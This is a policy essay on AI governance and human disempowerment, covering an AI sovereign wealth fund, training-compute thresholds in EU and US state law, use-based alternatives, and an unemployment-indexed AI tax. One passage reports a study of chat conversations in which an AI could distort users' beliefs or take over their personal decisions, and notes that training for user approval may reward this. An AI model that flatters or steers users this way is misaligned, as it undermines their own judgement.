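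In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and suggests distributing 5% of it a year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person. The payment would be yearly, as Fortune (2026) reports, although a headline in the libertarian magazine Reason calls it monthly. Paying every adult $1,000 a month at the same 5% rate would require a fund of about $65 trillion.

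Nobody would have a legal right to the $1,000. The Senate bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5%, on direct payments or on things like health care and housing, so Congress would have to vote for the payment each year. Alaskans learned in 2017 that their dividend had the same weakness. The bill also bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. If the cash came from company dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, half of it to their other shareholders, but several leading AI developers do not yet make a profit.

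A commission of seven would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would choose as many of each company's directors as the public's shares allowed, and publish how it voted. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when doing so reduced profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own. Citizens could influence the commission only by electing politicians.

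Critics think this gives the state too much power. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the bill a form of "crony capitalism". The article adds that the levy would probably lower the valuations that the $7 trillion depends on, and that companies could hardly sustain the fund if they voted against their own financial interests. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that government directors with the same goals on every company's board could end up coordinating the whole industry. The bill forbids this, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

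The conflict between profit and the commission's other goals matters most for disempowerment. If a safety rule or a limit on automation cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year. This would give voters a small reason to side with the industry against the rule, and a much stronger one if the payments grew enough to live on. The government would also depend directly on AI profits, and Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder democracy when governments depended on oil profits in this way. However, the commission could use its votes to stop a company from lobbying for laws that speed up automation, which no cash transfer can do.

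Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, which would give people shares of their own. The table compares it with the other two arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who votes the shares | How a person could lose the income |
|---|---|---|
| Annual transfer from taxes | Existing shareholders | The legislature cuts the payment |
| Sanders's fund | A public commission | Congress votes for less, or the companies pay smaller dividends |
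| Shares in each person's name | Each owner | She sells them, the companies pay smaller dividends, or the state taxes or seizes them |

Shares owned by individual citizens are harder for a government to take away, but poor people may have to sell theirs. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to get cash. A ban on selling would prevent this, but small shareholders seldom vote and would struggle to coordinate against a founder with a large stake.

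Sanders's bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. But the idea has support in the industry it would tax: OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic a national fund with stakes in AI, though neither proposed giving up half its shares.

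### Amount, source or legal security?

The legal security of the transfers probably matters most for citizens' influence. People whose income depends on next year's budget vote have a reason to be careful about opposing the government, however large the payment. Alaska's governor halved a popular payment with a single veto. The evidence on where the money comes from is too mixed to rank that factor first. Norway's oil income has not made its government unaccountable, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people watch tax money more closely than other revenue.

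A guaranteed payment that doesn't cover food and rent leaves people dependent on someone else, so the amount matters up to that point. Beyond it, a larger payment helps mainly if people can save part of it. So a modest income that politicians could reduce only by changing the constitution would probably protect people's influence better than a generous one that Congress had to approve every year.

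This ranking relies heavily on one American state, and a constitution protects people only while courts and officials obey it. Kuwait's emir, for example, suspended parts of his country's constitution. Norway's spending guideline has no legal force, but it has lasted since 2001 because the main parties accept it and answer to voters whose work and taxes the country still needs. A legal guarantee can help people keep power they already have but does little to replace power they have lost, so they would have to win it while employers and governments still depended on them.

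## How training-compute thresholds work and how they age

A compute threshold applies to the company that trains an AI model, whereas taxes and transfers apply later, once AI has started to do people's work. The threshold is set in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. As of December 2026, the main European threshold is 10^25 operations, and American states use 10^26, ten times as many.

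### Estimating training compute

An AI model has parameters of its own, the numbers inside it that training adjusts (they have nothing to do with policy parameters). For each token of training text, the model multiplies almost every parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

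6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that it has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. These figures give 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

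When a developer publishes neither figure, analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, if 16,000 chips can each perform at most 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, they perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model like Meta's.

Training compute is harder to estimate for newer models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high. Many models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from it takes another six, but developers rarely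 reveal how many attempts they use.

Lawmakers still had good reasons to choose this measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute correlates with capability, that developers know early how much they will use, and that outsiders can check the figure. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a trained model, which the developer may already be using internally. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also says that legislators rely on compute mainly because it makes possibly dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

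### The numbers in law

The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, safety tests and security for any model above that threshold, or above 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known model exceeded the higher threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures reused the 10^26 threshold.

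| Law | Number | Second criterion | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | 10^23 (from guidelines) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025 |
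| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement every two years | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Similar, with a yearly independent audit | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

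According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, European Union law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider has to notify the Commission but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of its data set and its types of input and output. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

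The Act gives no figure for general-purpose models as a whole, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied one of 10^23 FLOP, up from 10^22 in the draft. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* equates this with a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large data set. The figure is only indicative. Freshfields, a law firm, points out that a versatile model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, and that a model limited to transcribing speech does not count, however much compute it took. A company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about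 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most customers would use to adapt a model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

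The Act's civil penalties, at most $1 million per violation, also apply only to the larger developers. A start-up that had raised billions but sold little could therefore train a model far above 10^26 with few duties and no risk of these fines.

As originally passed, New York's RAISE Act applied to models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment replaced the cost criterion with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois went further than either state in July 2026 with a law requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois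 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first.

Congress has not set a compute threshold. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI contains no compute figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A proposed Frontier AI Act would override state rules for three years, a period Utah state representative Doug Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

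### More models above the line, more capability below it

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers spend more on training and chips improve. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in October 2025. Crowell & Moring give projections of about 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

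Meanwhile, developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls nearly threefold a year (range 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^26 FLOP.

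| Years later | At 1.8-fold a year | At 3-fold a year | At 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the same capability drops below the American threshold immediately and below the European one after a little over two years. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2026 would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of October 2023, when Biden signed his order. In terms of capability, the threshold had become 27 times as permissive, though no legislature had voted to change it.

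These gains may not be equally available to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement comes from methods that help more at larger scales, and that small models have improved far more slowly than the average suggests. That would slow the rate at which capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. But the average also hides large jumps. Five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek released V3 and reported that it beat Meta's model on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek ran those tests itself, and Meta's model was probably not as efficient as it could have been, so the comparison is weak evidence about the average rate of improvement.

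#### Distillation

Developers can also train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the smaller model saw each of them twice, this training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the smaller model's original training would have needed. The resulting model outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on a difficult mathematics competition.

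A recital to the EU Act counts the compute used to generate such examples, but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the model that generated them. New York's original bill expressly covered some distilled models, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced it, has no such clause.

#### Reinforcement learning

All three state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward the threshold, but a small amount can add a great deal of capability. Through reinforcement learning alone, an experimental version of R1 improved from about 16% to over 70% on the same competition, for less than a tenth of what DeepSeek said it had spent training the underlying V3. If cost is a fair guide to compute, V3's training and the reinforcement learning together used less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The finished R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1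 on several tests, yet on this estimate it fell below the threshold for the European presumption.

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large initial training run. A company's newest and most capable model is therefore not necessarily the one furthest above a compute threshold, although Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again. Because OpenAI had not published GPT-5's training compute, outsiders could not be sure whether it was above 10^26.

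#### Inference compute

A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it work for longer. In December 2024, the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of abstract puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them in the lower-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Training compute was the same in both cases. A law can't use a general conversion rate to add the two kinds of compute together, because the benefit of longer work varies from task to task.

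As early as February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* warned that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the 10^25 threshold, and that an under-resourced Commission might struggle to classify models correctly. The Commission could in principle use its power to designate models below the threshold to catch one like R1, but officials would have to find and assess the model, work the threshold was supposed to spare them. EU and state laws also provide for reviews of their thresholds, but as of December 2026 the original numbers still apply everywhere.

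### A filter or a measure of danger?

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter that regulators can use to choose which models to examine more closely, without claiming that it measures risk. They think evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what the developer has to do. They considered several alternatives, including effective compute, which multiplies the operations performed by an estimate of how much more efficient training methods have become. That would correct for the drift in the table above, but regulators and developers would have to agree on the efficiency estimate, and plausible estimates after three years range from 6-fold to almost 150-fold.

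Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. For example, she notes that Falcon 180B, released in 2023, was outperformed the following year by the much smaller Llama 3 8B. This example is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Llama 3 8B had about 22 times fewer parameters, but Meta trained it on over four times as much text, so it still used about a fifth of the compute. Even so, a fivefold reduction in seven months is faster than the threefold yearly rate.

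California's official advisers shared some of her doubts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from a working group that the governor convened after vetoing an earlier bill. According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a blog post by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the group thought static thresholds miss risky small models and catch harmless large ones. For example, a threshold could exempt a small model that helps people write malware but cover a large one that only analyses business data and perhaps needs no scrutiny.

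That is a reasonable description of risk, but it is circular as a rule for deciding whom to regulate, because nobody knows that a model can write malware until someone has tested it, and the law has to specify who must test. A compute threshold is a poor way to identify those developers, but it can be applied before the model exists. The revenue test that the three states added has a similar advantage. Revenue is easy to audit and doesn't shrink when training becomes more efficient, so the test partly compensates for the ageing of compute thresholds where established companies are concerned. It doesn't help with a small company that has an efficient model, because such a company may fall below both thresholds.

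If the threshold is only a filter, setting it too high is a much worse mistake than setting it too low, because a dangerous model below it escapes scrutiny altogether, while the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork. That argues for a low threshold with light duties, followed by heavier duties for models that do badly in testing. The EU's two tiers roughly fit this pattern, although its second tier also depends on compute. The American states combine a high threshold with light duties, which is hard to justify if the threshold is only a filter. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and it acknowledged that their models might one day need a law of their own.

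### Has the threshold changed what developers do?

So far, the American thresholds seem to have changed mainly what developers report. SB 53 states that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. A developer can meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in the document it already issues with a new model. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version notes that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain their own.

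One duty goes further by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which gives legal force to promises it could previously ignore. But the developer writes the framework itself, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it and a much smaller share for the largest.

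The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so crossing the threshold could have been a reason not to release a model. The amended Act requires these developers to review their own risk assessments before deployment but lets them decide whether to deploy. The European duties come closest to regulating conduct, because providers must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. However, the Commission could not fine providers for failing to do so until August 2026, so there is little enforcement from which to judge the effect.

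Reporting can change behaviour even without a standard, as it did in Meadows' example of factory emissions. But developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP each define their own danger levels, which makes them harder to compare than factories. California also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law. The public will see an anonymised yearly summary, and the first is not due until January 2027.

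In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53's main purpose as producing evidence for later laws, and say that California still has to decide which companies such policies should cover. On that view, it would be unfair to fault the threshold for changing developers' conduct little. But a government could not slow the release of more capable models by lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, because the additional developers it covered would have to explain their conduct but could still release whatever they liked.

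## Why training compute says little about people being replaced

Suppose two companies each train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Each training run takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the European threshold. One model attracts a few hundred users, nearly all researchers. Employers use the other to rank job applicants, phone companies use it to answer customers, and a ministry uses it to decide benefit claims. European law puts both models in the same category and gives both companies the same duties, though the second company may find more risks to assess. Neither company has any duties under the American state laws, which start at 10^26 FLOP.

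How much influence people lose to the two models depends on who uses them and for what, which training compute does not measure.

### Small models and many firms

An occupation could also disappear without any model coming near the threshold. Suppose an insurer's 100 claims handlers divide their time equally between five tasks: reading claims, checking policies, estimating damage, looking for fraud and writing to customers. The insurer buys a separate model for each task, and each model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training each one takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 7% of the European threshold, and training all five takes 36% of it. If the insurer introduces one model a year, it needs 20 fewer handlers each year and none after five years. Twenty insurers that did the same with their own models would use 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no law applies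 a threshold to the combined training compute of separate models.

A legislature could lower the threshold to 10^23 to cover these models, but it would then also cover many models that replace nobody, and developers would still report on each model separately. No developer could tell the government how many claims handlers insurers still employed, because that depends on every insurer's decisions over several years. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could likewise lose influence in general through many small shifts, without any single transformative advance in AI.

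In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. All three attach duties to training but not to inference, which means running a finished model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) explains that training-compute thresholds aim to identify dangerous models, regardless of how people use them.

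The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require human oversight of AI that ranks job applicants or decides benefit claims, however little compute its training took. But an employer could comply with these rules and still replace most of its recruiters.

### How much people delegate

The same model can take over more or less of the work depending on the product around it. For Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), researchers rated how much autonomy people gave the company's Claude models, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared chat products with Claude Code, in which the model carries out longer tasks by itself. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to the model in Claude Code. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat but a single prompt in Claude Code. The gap averaged 0.37 points, and was still 0.26 points among conversations with Anthropic's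 Sonnet models, so the choice of model explains only part of it. (People who choose Claude Code may also be keener to delegate, which the comparison does not rule out.)

Anthropic's usage figures do not show a steady rise in delegation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API, the interface through which a company's own software calls the model, was automated, with little human input during the task. On the chat site Claude.ai the share was about 50%, and Anthropic (2026) found that it had fallen to 45% by November. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), automation through the API also fell sharply by February, although automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months.

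These percentages count conversations and requests, so a decision about someone's mortgage counts the same as a request for a recipe. They also cover only one provider. The tasks of translators and interpreters make up 0.71% of Claude use, mostly checking and support, according to Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026). That figure is weak evidence about translators' jobs, because a client who replaces a translator may well use dedicated translation software.

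Delegation has gone much further inside Anthropic, though an AI developer is not a typical employer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with employees put in six hours for every hour the employees worked. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so employees still controlled much of the pace.

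Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for another report, *Working with AI*, published in November 2026. According to a Japanese summary by HeadTopics, only two said that employees had lost jobs to automation, but about two thirds had hired fewer people because of AI, and ten had hired more. An occupation can therefore shrink through reduced hiring even if no one is dismissed.

#### Influence over one's own life

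*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, one Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on whether they could leave users with false beliefs, and whether users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI.

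The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Signs that users had actually acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and regretting it, appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because people seldom return to tell a chatbot about their regrets.

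Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations with user feedback. The cause is unknown, but it may be a change in which users gave feedback. Users rated moderate and severe cases more favourably than the average conversation, so a company that trains its models to please users may have little reason to discourage such cases.

The check on the AI's ratings was fairly loose. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

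The study also provides little evidence about people losing their place in the economy or the state, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a more permanent and structural problem. That problem and personal disempowerment may occur in different areas of work. Software accounts for about 40% of the conversations and has some of the lowest rates of personal disempowerment, yet coding is also the work businesses delegate most to Claude.

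#### Decisions by government

Data on government decisions are much scarcer. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, over twice as many as a year earlier. But the inventories count a tool that summarises meetings the same as one that flags people for fraud, and they don't show how often officials follow the tools' advice.

A government can automate important decisions with hardly any computation. From 2016, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, many of whom had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing. The calculation involved no machine learning, so its training compute was zero.

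### Numbers that follow use

Governments could attach duties to measures of how much people use AI or how many people it replaces. The two kinds of measure have different weaknesses.

| Number | What it measures | Who could count it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people or firms have access | The provider | Sell through resellers or publish the model for anyone to run |
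| Revenue | What customers pay the provider | Auditors and tax authorities | Bundle AI with other software, or build a model for its own use |
| Inference compute | How much computation the use takes | Cloud companies | Run the model on its own hardware or split the work between clouds |
| AI share of decisions or output | How much AI decides or produces | The organisation using AI, checked by auditors | Have people approve decisions without reading them |
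| Minimum staffing or reserved jobs | How many people an employer keeps | Labour inspectors | Keep people in posts with no real authority |

#### Users

The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that the AI Act also has a user criterion, which presumes that a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. The Commission can consider this criterion and the number of registered end users when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

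Heim and Koessler reject user numbers as an initial filter because nobody knows them before release. This objection matters less for displacement, which mostly begins after release. A more serious problem is that user numbers leave out the people a model affects. A ministry that uses a model to decide a million benefit claims counts as one user, the same as a florist who uses it to write advertisements.

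#### Revenue

The revenue test in the American state laws still works when training becomes more efficient, but not when AI prices fall. Suppose a provider charges $4 for a task that would take a person an hour and cost $40. It reaches $500 million in revenue after 125 million tasks, which is a year's work for about 62,500 full-time employees. At $0.40 per task, it could do the work of 625,000 people before reaching the same revenue. A fixed revenue cutoff therefore becomes more permissive as AI gets cheaper, much as a fixed compute threshold does as training improves.

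#### Inference compute

Inference compute seems to be a better measure than training compute of how much work AI does, and there is some evidence for this. In Anthropic's June data, the kinds of output for which people delegated more also used more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. But more computation can also go with more human involvement. Chat conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid, and had about 50% more user turns.

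*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud companies report customers whose inference compute passes a threshold set above the model's training compute. Suppose the employers, phone companies and ministry from the first example put 100 million cases a year through their model, at 5,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^23 FLOP a year, so they would need 120 years to match the training compute. If the model worked as an agent and used 500,000 tokens per case, they would match it in about 14 months with the same number of cases per year.

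Others want to count inference because it makes models more capable. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests weighting the two in a similar way. A combined measure would help a regulator find dangerous capabilities, but Ord warns that whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how someone was using it. The measure also wouldn't show how many people the model had replaced.

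Inference compute is also harder to count than training compute. A developer rents a large cluster for months to train a model, whereas inference consists of many small, often automated requests. Ansari rates 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference as already having a commercial basis, but only where the company running the model cooperates. To learn what the requests are for, a cloud company would have to examine its customers' business and intrude on their users' privacy. It would also be unable to monitor models that firms run on their own machines.

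#### The AI share of decisions

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments could track AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and their role in courts, policymaking and the security forces. They could also track the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people still understand their own laws.

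AI's share of GDP could understate how much human work AI had replaced if it counted only spending on AI. If AI took over all of an occupation's $40 tasks for $4 each, that spending would be only a tenth of the old wage bill, even though people no longer did any of the work.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. People still supervised that work, so the figure depends on how the company distinguishes leading from collaborating. It has no legal consequences now, but if a law attached duties to it, companies could lower it by having people sign off on more decisions.

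An official's signature on a system's recommendation is weak evidence that she reviewed it carefully. If she approves 300 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 90 seconds for each. Auditors could test her review by planting known errors and counting how many she catches, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. This would be more informative than counting how often she overrules the system, because a low rate could mean that the system is good or that she isn't looking.

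#### Human staffing

Governments could set a minimum number of human staff, or reserve certain jobs for people, without measuring AI. New Jersey, for example, bans self-service petrol, so its filling stations need attendants. A staffing rule for claims handling would apply whether an insurer used one large model or five small ones, and it could also keep jobs from gradually disappearing as the insurer hired fewer people. The remaining handlers would have some leverage, because the insurer could not legally operate without them.

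That leverage would depend on a law the legislature could repeal, and the law would become more expensive to keep as AI got cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the incentive to circumvent such limits grows with the value they sacrifice. An employer could keep the required number of people but give them nothing to decide. Human review may become nominal even when the employer means well. Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produced, so someone reviewing the output of several colleagues' agents could only skim it.

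### What compute thresholds can still contribute

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that nobody designed them to prevent displacement. Heim and Koessler, who defend them only as a first filter, say that most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on training compute. It makes sense to examine each model before release if it could help someone build a weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas an insurer does no comparable harm when it automates its first claim.

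The reporting requirements that come with compute thresholds could still help. Developers of the largest models also account for a good deal of AI use, and many already have to report to regulators. A legislature could add questions about how many tokens they serve to each industry and how much of the work customers delegate. Anthropic's voluntary reports show that a developer can publish such figures without revealing individual conversations. Developers could also report how far they have automated their own research, which would be an early sign of what other employers might do.

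But a developer can't see whether an insurer that buys its model has dismissed anyone or stopped recruiting. Anthropic began surveying its users in April 2026 partly because its data didn't cover Claude's effects outside their sessions, and the respondents were not representative of workers in general. The insurer knows how many claims handlers it employs and which decisions they still make. A government that wanted to track displacement would therefore have to question employers as well, including those whose models fall far below any compute threshold.

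## Rules that adjust the numbers automatically

A fixed policy number becomes outdated if legislators don't update it, as the compute thresholds have. The usual remedy is indexing, a rule that ties the number to a measured quantity so that the policy number changes without a new decision.

Some indexing only preserves a number's value. A pension that rises with prices buys the same goods each year, but paying it has little effect on prices. By contrast, a tax that rises with unemployment and funds jobs brings unemployment back down. This is a balancing loop, which Meadows ranked above any parameter, although its strength still depends on a parameter.

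### How much of a disturbance remains

Suppose AI would raise unemployment by D points if the government did nothing, and an indexed rule removes g points for every point that remains. The remaining rise R is then D − gR, which gives

R = D / (1 + g)

Here g is the gain of a balancing loop, so a higher g makes the outcome smaller. The table applies the formula to a rise of 5 points.

| Gain g | Unemployment the rule removes | Rise that remains |
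|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 4 points | 1 point |

No finite gain removes the whole rise, because the tax rate stays up only if some extra unemployment remains. Each increase in g removes a little more of the rise, and the formula has no critical value. In a reinforcing loop, by contrast, the outcome changes completely as the gain passes 1.

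The United States already has loops of this kind. When unemployment rises, the Federal Reserve usually cuts interest rates and more people draw unemployment benefits, both of which support spending. But these loops may be weaker against unemployment caused by AI. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) quotes Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, who warned that the central bank might be unable to relieve such unemployment without adding to inflation.

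### A tax rate tied to unemployment

The clearest attempt to build such a loop for AI is H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. Each company would pay 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that these rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise when it is higher.

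Casar said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* that the bill uses revenue as well as tokens to calculate the tax because a company could shrink a pure token tax by changing its definition of a token. In most cases the revenue calculation would probably determine the tax owed. For a company with $100 million of AI revenue and tokens worth the same amount, the revenue calculation gives $3 million and the token calculation gives $2 million. The token calculation gives the larger figure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for example because the company gives much of its service away.

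According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, the tax rates follow U-4, the official unemployment rate plus discouraged workers. These are people who want a job and have looked within the past year but have stopped because they think there are none. U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point above the official rate. The tax would start one year after the bill became law. The Treasury, working with the Commerce and Labor departments, could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency. A government might well regard mass unemployment as such an emergency, so the automatic adjustment could be suspended when it matters most.

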